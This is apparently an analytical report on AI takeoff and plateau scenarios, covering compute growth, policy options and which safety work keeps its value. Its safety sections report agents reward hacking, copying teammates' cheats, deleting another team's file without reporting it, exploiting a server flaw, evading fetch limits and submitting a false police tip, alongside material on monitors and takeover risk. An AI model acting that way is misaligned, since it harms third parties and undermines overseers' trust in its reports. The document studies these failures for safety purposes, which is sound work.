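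However, the rules have a serious loophole. They cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer. Suppose the best model that has completed a six-month wait took 4 × 10^25 calculations to train. If training efficiency doubles every three months, by the end of the wait a new model can match it with just 10^25 and be exempt. Faster software progress would exempt more models, so the rule would fail in the scenario it is meant for. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

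They also criticise the bill's enforcement, because no independent party would have to verify companies' compute reports until October 2028. They still support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They hope, "quite optimistically", that it would gain about a year.

The following table shows the likely direction of each policy's effect, not its size.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Moderate takeoff | Plateau |
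|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Helps if already in place | Helps | Helps |
| Technical expertise in government | Helps if already in place | Helps | Helps |
| Repairing software and other basic defences | Mostly neutral | Helps | Helps |
| Open release of the strongest models | Harms | Helps early, harms later | Probably helps, but also arms attackers |
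| Giving defenders early access to a new model | Neutral for takeover risk | Helps | Helps briefly |
| Costly licences that keep out new developers | Helps only if all leading developers obey | Harms early, may help later | Harms |
| Waiting period before new models do AI research | Helps if it covers small models | Helps | Almost neutral |
| Cap on research compute | Helps if it starts in time | Helps | Harms by delaying useful progress |
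| Power to halt a dangerous model | Helps if officials find out in time | Helps | Neutral unless officials misuse it |

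## What would remain dangerous if AI levelled off near human performance?

Even if AI stopped becoming more capable, it could keep changing society for years. Its effects depend on how many copies are running, how quickly and cheaply they work, and what people use them for, all of which can change while ability stays the same.

### More workers of the same ability

Training a person as a tax adviser adds one tax adviser, but once an AI model learns the job, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents on today's most capable models to work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could match the hours of about 8 billion. For comparison,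 the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These figures cover only hours worked, not the quality of the work.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Suppose a plateau begins when there are a million AI agents, each as good as a competent office worker. Because they run day and night, they work as many hours as 4.2 million people with 40-hour weeks. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, there will be 21 million agents after two years and 97 million after three, when they will work as many hours as about 400 million people, even if each agent is no better at its job than when the plateau began.

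That pace may not last. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, and most of the gap between the two growth rates came from newer chips that suit agents better. To write each word, a chip has to fetch large parts of the model and a record of the conversation from memory, so faster memory lets the same computing power serve more agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced a measure that includes memory and the links between chips. But faster memory stops helping once the calculations become the bottleneck.

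In May, Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, and that the slower of the two would determine the long-run growth rate. At 3.4-fold a year, the million agents would grow to 39 million after three years instead of 97 million. At 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, they would grow to 16 million.

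Someone also has to pay for the work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the planned compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. In May, Epoch AI had expected a shortage of compute because the amount of text that AI systems process was growing about tenfold a year. If there is a glut instead, companies will buy fewer chips, but each agent will become cheaper to use.

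The price of a given level of AI performance is already falling exponentially, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that it is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. If the price halved every year during a plateau, a task that cost $3.20 at the start would cost 10 cents after five years. At that price, a landlord could have AI check every lease, and a government could have it read every suspicious email in the country.

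### How uneven the plateau would be

If AI stopped improving today, it would be far better than humans at some kinds of work and worse at others. It has solved famous open problems in mathematics and found the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid, though not an immediate threat.

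Yet the best public models still do not match human professionals on most freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so these results show no sign of a plateau.

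AI could also keep improving at some tasks after its overall score levelled off. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects this of language models, gives the example of a chess engine taking a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Its score would stay at 50% even if each new version easily beat the last at chess. An AI with a similar profile might keep getting better at hacking while remaining unable to run a company.

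### Dangers that need no further progress

Misuse would probably spread during a plateau because weaker developers would catch up. If the best model is six months ahead of the best open model when progress at the frontier stops, anyone may be able to download an equally capable one six months later.

Open models can already do serious damage. In a test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, then made webpages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline and couldn't get the same result with Chrome. A plateau would at least give software makers time to find ways to deliver fixes faster.

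Some deception is already about as easy as it can get. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults could spot about 71% of the pictures made by early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but their success rate fell to 54% with image models that came out in 2025 or later. Guessing would be right about half the time, so better image models could hardly make these pictures more convincing.

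Power could become more concentrated even as the models spread. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a hundred million copies takes an enormous number of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In a plateau, the advantage would therefore pass from whoever has the best model to whoever has the most chips. A government with enough chips could watch its whole population without relying on thousands of human informers, who might refuse to take part or reveal what they were doing.

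People could lose their jobs to AI that never gets better. Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 for each of 100 projects. It switches to having AI attempt every project first, at $10 each, and pays $50 to check each result. If 41 are good enough, it pays freelancers for the other 59 and spends $35,500 instead of $50,000. Freelancers lose 41% of the work. But if checking costs more than $195 a project, using AI saves nothing. Companies could find cheaper ways to check AI's work during a plateau, so jobs could keep disappearing for years.

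People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI seizing power. Suppose a city lets AI draft its budget. The drafts are good, so officials check them less each year, and new staff never learn to write one. After fifteen years, nobody at city hall can tell whether the budget serves the residents. Toby Ord notes a similar loss in research, where a scientist who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. Governments may also listen less to their citizens if AI does enough of the work that they no longer need those citizens' taxes and cooperation. A plateau would at least give voters time to notice and object, if enough of them still understood what AI was doing for them.

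A plateau also doesn't rule out an AI takeover. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that he had only recently considered whether language models might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity, even if other kinds of AI could be much stronger. He thought it wouldn't happen, but wasn't confident enough to argue against preparing for it. The risk comes partly from how many copies of a model could be running. Copies share the same flaws, so if one would betray its users under certain conditions, millions might do so at the same time.

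### What ends a plateau

A plateau's cause affects how suddenly it would end and how much warning people would get.

| Cause | Likely end | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Money runs out | Revenue recovers, or cheap chips let research resume | Months to years if investment recovers first |
| Chips run short | New factories open | Years |
| Training data runs short | AI learns from experience at work, or from fewer examples | Years in the first case, little in the second |
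| The current method reaches its limit | Researchers find another method | Possibly none outside one company |
| Governments impose a ceiling | Governments lift it, or someone breaks it | Months to years before a repeal, possibly none before a secret breach |

The AI industry could run out of money for further scaling. Epoch AI argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that companies would have to build data centres even faster. Capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so this would take "dramatic economic changes".

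If investors returned after a financial collapse, the change would be easy to see, since companies would announce new bonds and data centres months before they had more compute. But the collapse would leave the existing chips in place, and companies with too few customers could use them for research. A better training method might then end the plateau before investment recovered, with much less warning.

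A shortage of chips would probably end more gradually. Memory is currently the main limit on AI chip production, according to Li and Bye. Outsiders can see new memory factories being built and estimate how much they will produce.

Data is harder to predict. Ord points out that a year's new books and scientific papers add little to the text models have already learned from. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by practising on problems where they can check their answers, but they can't do the same for running a business. If businesses used AI widely during a plateau, developers could gradually collect the experience their models lacked. A technique that let models learn from far fewer examples would end the plateau much more suddenly.

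### When a new method brings the danger

Byrnes thinks language models will probably level off before they can transform the world, and that a different kind of AI will then transform it. He therefore objects to people who treat the limits of language models as proof that AI won't threaten humanity. The case for worrying about superintelligence is older than language models and doesn't depend on them. Byrnes says he would feel slightly less worried if language models were enough to produce transformative AI.

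The kind of AI Byrnes fears would rely much more on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). He thinks this is central to how the human brain works and generally makes AI harder to keep safe. He estimates that a brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. He believes that with better algorithms, transformative AI might need no more compute than GPT-4, and perhaps much less.

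Byrnes considers 10 or 20 years ample time to invent and refine methods that barely exist today. Nobody can tell when the right idea will come. For example, Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes sees no clear reason why someone couldn't have found it 20 years earlier.

One reader objected that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, developed through many small improvements. If its successor develops the same way, people will see weak versions before dangerous ones. Another suggested that an unknown method might be easy to control. Byrnes's distinction between methods has become less sharp since 2023, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train language models. That makes it less likely that language models will level off for the reason he gave, but it brings them closer to the kind of AI that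 worries him.

On Byrnes's view, the greatest danger is that people may relax too soon. After five years without much progress, a government might close its AI safety institute just as a small team was getting a new AI method to work. Officials watching for large data centres might never notice the team, because it would need few chips.

### Would stockpiled compute make the later takeoff faster?

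The next takeoff could be faster if companies kept buying chips throughout the plateau. A developer that found a better method could run many more AI researchers and their experiments than it could have when the plateau began.

Suppose the plateau lasts three years and the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, ending up about 18 times as large. Research will speed up by less than that, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If it speeds up by the square root of 18, it will be about four times as fast, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year will last less than three months. If compute grows by only 20% a year, the same takeoff will last about nine months.

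Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes much of the recent speed of AI progress to resources that people had built up for other purposes. Chip factories could switch to making AI chips, and there was already a vast amount of digital text to train on. The supply of AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. But once existing factories have switched, companies have to build new ones, which takes longer.

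A plateau might not leave so much compute ready to use, because companies might not buy many chips if AI had stopped improving. This is most likely if the plateau begins because money has run out. But if AI near human level were already profitable, companies would have good reason to keep buying chips.

Most of the chips would also be in use already. Customers would object if a developer suddenly stopped serving them, and some chips would belong to hospitals or banks that had no interest in AI research. A developer could still switch its own chips to research and try to rent more, and a valuable enough discovery would justify the cost.

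A new method might not suit the chips either. If the capacity to run today's agents grew 4.6-fold a year, it would be 97 times larger after three years, while raw computing power, growing 2.6-fold a year, would be only 18 times larger. A new method that needed raw speed more than fast memory would therefore benefit much less from the stockpile than today's agents would.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that reaching AGI sooner may be safer because less unused compute would have built up, so takeoff might be slower. The argument depends on how useful time is before takeoff compared with during it. If a six-month delay made the later takeoff three months shorter, the delay would still be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff was more than twice as useful as a month before it. A delay would be more useful during a plateau near human performance than it would be now, because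 researchers would have human-level systems to study instead of today's. The case for hurrying would therefore be weaker.

### Ord's moratorium

Ord wants governments to impose a moratorium on developing superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because people expect a pause to end automatically, whereas society would have to find a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. He thinks companies should meet ordinary standards of evidence before they expose strangers to enormous risks, and that most of the world should seriously consider superintelligence before anyone builds it. He notes that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures as a basis for policy, but Ord's argument about standards of evidence doesn't depend on them, because companies would have to show that their systems are safe.

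Ord hasn't decided exactly what a moratorium should prohibit. It could set a ceiling on capability, limit how much AI may improve each year or restrict the computing power that AI may use for AI research. A ceiling would create a plateau, but officials would need reliable tests to enforce it. An annual limit would still let AI improve slowly.

Limits on computing power could push researchers towards the methods that Byrnes fears. He argued in 2023 that pausing the largest training runs would probably do harm if transformative AI came from outside the current approach, because more people would look for better algorithms instead. One reader replied that language models help with all kinds of research, so restricting them would also slow the search for new algorithms. Byrnes agreed that there were considerations on both sides. A ceiling on capability would avoid much of the risk of pushing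 researchers towards other methods, because it would apply to any method.

Ord also lists ways that a moratorium could backfire. It could provoke a political backlash. It could let compute accumulate, which would make the next takeoff faster. It could also leave many developers just below the ceiling, ready to race as soon as governments lifted it. A company that is a year ahead when a five-year moratorium starts could spend several months on extra safety work without losing its lead. By the end, a dozen companies might have reached the ceiling, and any of them could fall behind by waiting a few weeks.

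But Ord thinks a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain, because investors would stop betting on superintelligence. That seems less likely if the moratorium has a fixed end date, since companies would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for that date. If compute still accumulated, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

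Countries would also need a way to check that others were obeying. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections or matched cuts in compute. He describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers during the Cold War, cut planes in half and left them where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments might do something similar with data centres, but this would offer little protection against a method that needed only a few chips.

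## Which safety work keeps its value after a plateau?

A plateau near human performance would leave people with AI that can already do serious harm, and with years to make it safer. Some safety work would become more useful in those years, while other work would have prepared for something that didn't happen. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the work address systems of present ability?
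- Does it build something that lasts?
- Would it still help if growth resumed?

In an invented example, a project lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points during a ten-year plateau. If the effect lasts, the project removes about 1 point of risk over the decade. If the effect fades by a fifth each year, because staff leave and tools go out of date, it removes less than half a point. Another project might do nothing during the plateau but cut the risk from the next takeoff by 2 points. If there is an even chance that growth resumes, this second project is worth as much as the first would be if its effect lasted.

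Work can therefore be valuable without passing all three parts of the test. But work that neither addresses present systems nor helps after growth resumes achieves nothing in a plateau of any length.

### What today's systems get wrong

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

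Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
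| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Developers could probably keep reducing the cheating rate during a plateau, and they would need to, because even a low rate matters when AI does a lot of work. At the rates in these tests, a model completing a million tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times if it were GPT-6.2 Astra and 628,000 times if it were Gemini 3.8 Flash.

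The exact figures are uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Barak describes current models as already quite aware of their situation. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

We can't tell from the results how often a much stronger system would cheat, or whether testers would notice. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. This view fits Anthropic's findings about models that learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved in more serious ways.

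Testing agents one at a time can also understate how often they cheat in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs agents in large teams therefore can't rely on a low cheating rate from single-agent tests.

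Some failures have already affected real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks for random webpages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On 18 July the model used a form to send the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but Anthropic didn't discover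 this until 28 September, 72 days later.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic's report can't be used to estimate how often such cases happen, because it includes only those the company found and doesn't give the number of uneventful runs. But it shows that faults in today's models can affect people who never chose to use them. It provides little evidence about stronger systems, which might understand their instructions better or be better at hiding what they had done.

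### Training and testing

Much of this misbehaviour comes from training that rewards a model for passing an automatic check, even if it passes without doing the work. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach. When a monitor detects cheating, their method stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This can remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learns the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, so it may not work on the largest ones. A plateau would give researchers time to test it on those.

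A model can know the rules and still break them. The UK AI Security Institute examined cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. The institute warned that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. In a plateau, rising capability would largely stop adding to the harm, although people would still give AI more important work.

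Honest reporting would limit the damage, because people can reject work if they know the AI took a shortcut. But when the institute asked about the cheating afterwards, the five models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Training models to follow people's intentions and report honestly helps with present systems, and developers can reuse the methods. It would probably still help if progress resumed with similar models, but a new kind of AI might need different training.

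Evaluations of dangerous abilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. When AI is improving that quickly, a result can be out of date within months, but in a plateau it could stay roughly right for years, long enough for governments to base rules on it.

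Evaluators would still have to repeat their tests, because people would keep finding better ways to use the same models. In late 2024, adding the best available software tools to leading models raised their average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. Tests also become less useful over time, because their questions can end up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this, but that becomes harder the longer a test is in use.

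Evaluations also give developers a baseline to improve on. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's, equivalent to ten hours instead of 15 minutes. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested, and attackers would also benefit from having years to study the same model.

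Tests can cover misbehaviour as well as ability. Anthropic has collected case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or coached a person who was acting for them. Once researchers have a concrete example, they can measure how often similar failures happen and build protections against them. The company also reports substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. If AI progress resumed after a plateau, evaluators could run these tests on each new model and see which problems had returned.

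### Looking inside models and supervising them

Interpretability could let people check a model without relying on what it writes. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, an Anthropic team found a pattern it called "desperation" in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. Developers might be able to use such patterns as a warning. But if they also trained the model to avoid triggering the warning, it could learn to misbehave undetected.

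A plateau would particularly help interpretability research. Mapping a model's internal workings takes a long time, and today a newer model may replace it before researchers finish. A detailed map would be much more useful if people used the same model for five years. The tools built to make it would probably work on similar successors, but researchers might have to start again with a different kind of AI.

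Oversight means checking what AI does and stopping it when necessary. People can't check everything. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and each reviewer can check 50, checking them all would take 20,000 reviewers. If an AI monitor picks out the most suspicious 1%, 200 reviewers are enough. However, monitors miss things, so the UK AI Security Institute, which uses one to count cheating, treats the results as a minimum.

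Companies therefore need other protections, such as limits on what agents can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that incidents the company disclosed in July showed it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It had needed several, including a way to verify that the environment was closed and monitoring that could intervene immediately. When Anthropic investigated its more serious incidents, it also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

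These protections address present systems, and companies can keep most of them when they change models. If capabilities began growing again, the protections would help most at the start. Weaker, trusted models could monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect critical systems from attack, though Forethought expects this to work less well if capabilities rise quickly. Even then, a monitor tested for years would be a better starting point than a new one.

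### What a plateau adds

Safety research needs trial and error, and a plateau allows much more of it. If each round of experiments takes six months, a three-month takeoff leaves no time for one, while a ten-year plateau leaves time for 20. Mistakes would also usually do less harm than with superintelligence, because people could more often notice and correct them.

Researchers would also have more stable systems to study. If a study takes nine months and companies replace their models every three, the results describe a model that is three generations old. In a plateau, the results might still apply to current models, but researchers would have to check, because developers would continue to release cheaper and retrained versions.

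AI could do much of the safety research, and people could run as many copies as they could pay for. There would be little time in a fast takeoff to check whether the results were trustworthy, but if progress plateaued, people could compare them with what happened later and learn which kinds of research AI does well.

Cheating by AI agents could make their safety research worse than useless. Suppose agents test 1,000 safety ideas, and the 20 that work all pass. If the agents cheat on 4.1% of the other 980 and report that those ideas passed too, about 40 of the 60 apparent successes, or two thirds, are false. The false share would be 28% at a cheating rate of 0.8%, and 97% at a rate of 62.8%. Training AI to report honestly therefore makes its safety research far more valuable.

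A second group of agents could repeat the tests. If they also cheated on 4.1% of the bad ideas, independently of the first group, only about two bad ideas would pass both times. But Vaid's experiments suggest hiding the first group's work from the second, because agents that see a successful cheat usually copy it.

Barak argues that people can't wait for AI to solve these problems, because in the meantime they will use it for increasingly high-stakes work. This applies in a plateau too, since a hospital or an army might give AI more responsibility every year even if the AI doesn't improve. People would therefore still need to do safety research at the start of the plateau.

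Theory for future kinds of AI doesn't make present systems safer, but a sound proof stays valid, and theory may be the only way to prepare for a new method that nobody can experiment on yet. Its value after a plateau depends on whether the new AI fits the theory's assumptions. AI could also speed up the work, since by late 2026 it could prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. People would still have to decide what to prove, because a proof about the wrong definition of safety wouldn't help, and a proof checker can't verify that the definition is right.

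### Power, jobs, treaties and people

AI near human level could replace some of the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse to help someone seize power. Barak wants laws to prevent "a country of IRS agents in a datacenter", a vast force of AI tax officials. Other safeguards could require government AI to refuse illegal orders, divide control of it among several institutions and let independent inspectors check it for secret instructions.

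Safeguards against concentration of power are already useful with present AI systems, and growth would make them more useful. Forethought expects slower progress to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks concentration of power second among these, after catastrophes such as pandemics and wars. But the safeguards would have to restrain the people already in power, who might later find AI too useful to accept limits. Passing the safeguards into law would therefore be safer at the start of a plateau than near the end.

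A plateau would also make it more important to prepare for job loss, since companies could keep finding new uses for the same AI. Some existing unemployment schemes are funded by a levy on wages, so they could fail just when people needed them. For example, 100 workers who each earn $50,000 and pay a 2% levy raise enough to give four unemployed people $25,000 each. If AI replaces 20 of those workers, the other 80 raise enough for only three. A scheme funded partly by taxes on profits would be less vulnerable. Such schemes could last for decades and might keep a country more stable if growth resumed, but they would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

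International agreements take years to negotiate, so a plateau would make them more realistic. Governments could start with dangers that already affect all of them, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals, and use that work to develop inspections and build trust. The inspections would still be valuable if AI progress sped up again, provided governments could update the agreement as developers learned to do more with less compute. But governments might not use the time. Barak thinks it hard to overestimate their "capability for inaction" and doubts they would use a pause wisely.

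Training new researchers is one of the best uses of a plateau, because they can train others. If the field grew by 10–25% a year from its roughly 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, it would have between 1,600 and 5,600 after ten years. Each extra researcher would then contribute less, but experienced people could switch to a new kind of AI if one appeared. New researchers can also do useful work while they are learning. For example, Hu, Ward and several colleagues developed their training method in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

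### What loses value, and what to keep as insurance

Emergency plans for a takeoff lasting weeks would lose most of their value in a plateau, because they depend on details that change every year, such as who runs each company, which computers it uses and which officials can act. But a plateau could end with little warning, so governments and companies should keep a short version of these plans. A full emergency team with a budget of $10 million a year would cost $100 million over a ten-year plateau. For a small fraction of that, one or two people could keep the contact lists, legal powers and shutdown procedures up to date and run a yearly exercise.

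Work tied to one company's lead would also lose value, because competitors would have time to catch up. Forethought notes that if progress stalled, today's leading companies could fall in value or lose their position. A safety system that runs only on one company's computers, or an agreement that depends on the goodwill of its current chief executive, might be useless by the end of the plateau. There is little reason to keep this work as insurance unless it can be transferred to other companies. Researchers can make that easier by publishing their methods, writing them into industry standards and getting to know people at several companies.

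Methods meant only for superintelligence would have no use during a plateau, and researchers could not test them properly. Keeping a small group at work on them would still be worthwhile, because they may take many years to develop, and a three-month takeoff after the plateau would leave too little time to start from scratch. The group could also look for parts of these methods that are useful earlier. For instance, a method for judging answers that no person can check might help with computer programs that are already too long for anyone to read.

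### Would companies do the work anyway?

Companies have good commercial reasons to make AI safer, since few customers want an agent that deletes their files or lies about what it has done. In a plateau, companies could no longer attract customers with much more capable models, so they might compete more on reliability. Bot Mutiny reports that after the incidents of 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it had described. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved some teams to security work and required them to meet set criteria before returning to their usual jobs.

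This is a good reason for outsiders not to duplicate routine product improvements, but the desire to sell agents isn't always enough to make companies fix these problems. Google and xAI want to sell agents too, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, so companies can improve when they try. Public tests give them a stronger reason to improve because customers can see the difference.

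Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. The false tip went to a police department that had no part in Anthropic's test, and the owners of a state database lost a fee when Claude used their data without paying. Such harms can damage a company's reputation only if someone finds out. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation of its more serious incidents.

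Companies have even less financial reason to do the rest of the work. A company gains little from a treaty that restricts it, a theory about kinds of AI it doesn't build, or a law that stops its largest government customer from abusing power. Cheaper competitors might also force it to cut back on monitoring during a plateau. People outside the companies will usually contribute most by testing models independently, protecting third parties, and doing work that no company can sell.

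### The work in all three scenarios

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much additional work of each kind would help if it started now. They do not account for how likely each scenario is.

| Work | Fast takeoff | Moderate takeoff | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow intent and report honestly | High for the first systems | High | High |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Medium; results may come too late | High | High if repeated |
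| Interpretability | Medium; high if ready in time | High | High |
| Human and automated oversight | High at the start, then lower | High | High |
| Safety research done by AI | Potentially very high, but hard to check | High | High |
| Theory for future kinds of AI | Low unless AI can finish it | Medium | Medium; high if a new method ends the plateau |
| Safeguards against seizures of power | High if in place early | High | High |
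| Preparation for job loss | Low | Medium | High for welfare, low for takeover risk |
| International agreements | Low unless already under way | High | High if they can adapt |
| Training new researchers | Low | Medium | High |
| Emergency plans for a takeoff of weeks | High | Low | Low; keep a short version |
| Work tied to one company's lead | High if it still leads | Falls as others catch up | Low; keep what can be moved |
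| Methods meant only for superintelligence | High if they work | Medium, rising later | Low; keep a small group |

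## How should effort be divided, and what should change the plan?

How to divide effort among the scenarios depends partly on timing, because some projects help only if they start years before anyone needs the results, while others can start later with no loss.

### When to do which work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which is that distant dangers are harder to see clearly. Cotton-Barratt's model also allows for this. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then discover that regulation would have achieved more, or that AI companies were going to do the research anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

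Other considerations favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and changing its direction, which saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement gives people or organisations lasting abilities, such as a degree or political influence, and they benefit for longer if they start sooner.
- Growth brings in people or money that then bring in more. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.
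- Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting a course, gaining abilities and growing, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He allowed for some early research because it can show whether a danger is real and helps attract academics and donors.

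That decade is over. The advice also relied on a survey in which experts' middle estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's middle estimate for transformative AI is now only 12 years away. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes 38 times as large in 26 years, but only five times as large in 12 and one and a half times as large in three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the first dangerous ones. Direct research therefore deserves a much larger share of effort than in 2014, especially research for a takeoff that starts soon. But if progress plateaus until someone invents a new kind of AI, today's researchers are nearly as nearsighted about it as Ord was in 2014 about current systems.

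### Hedging against an early arrival

In his 2026 Forethought essay, Ord advises people to hedge against transformative AI arriving early by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He compares governments to a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it will erupt within one year or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because if it turned out to have ten years, it would regret having only an evacuation plan.

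It is harder to say how large the hedge should be. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The harm from too much precaution is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

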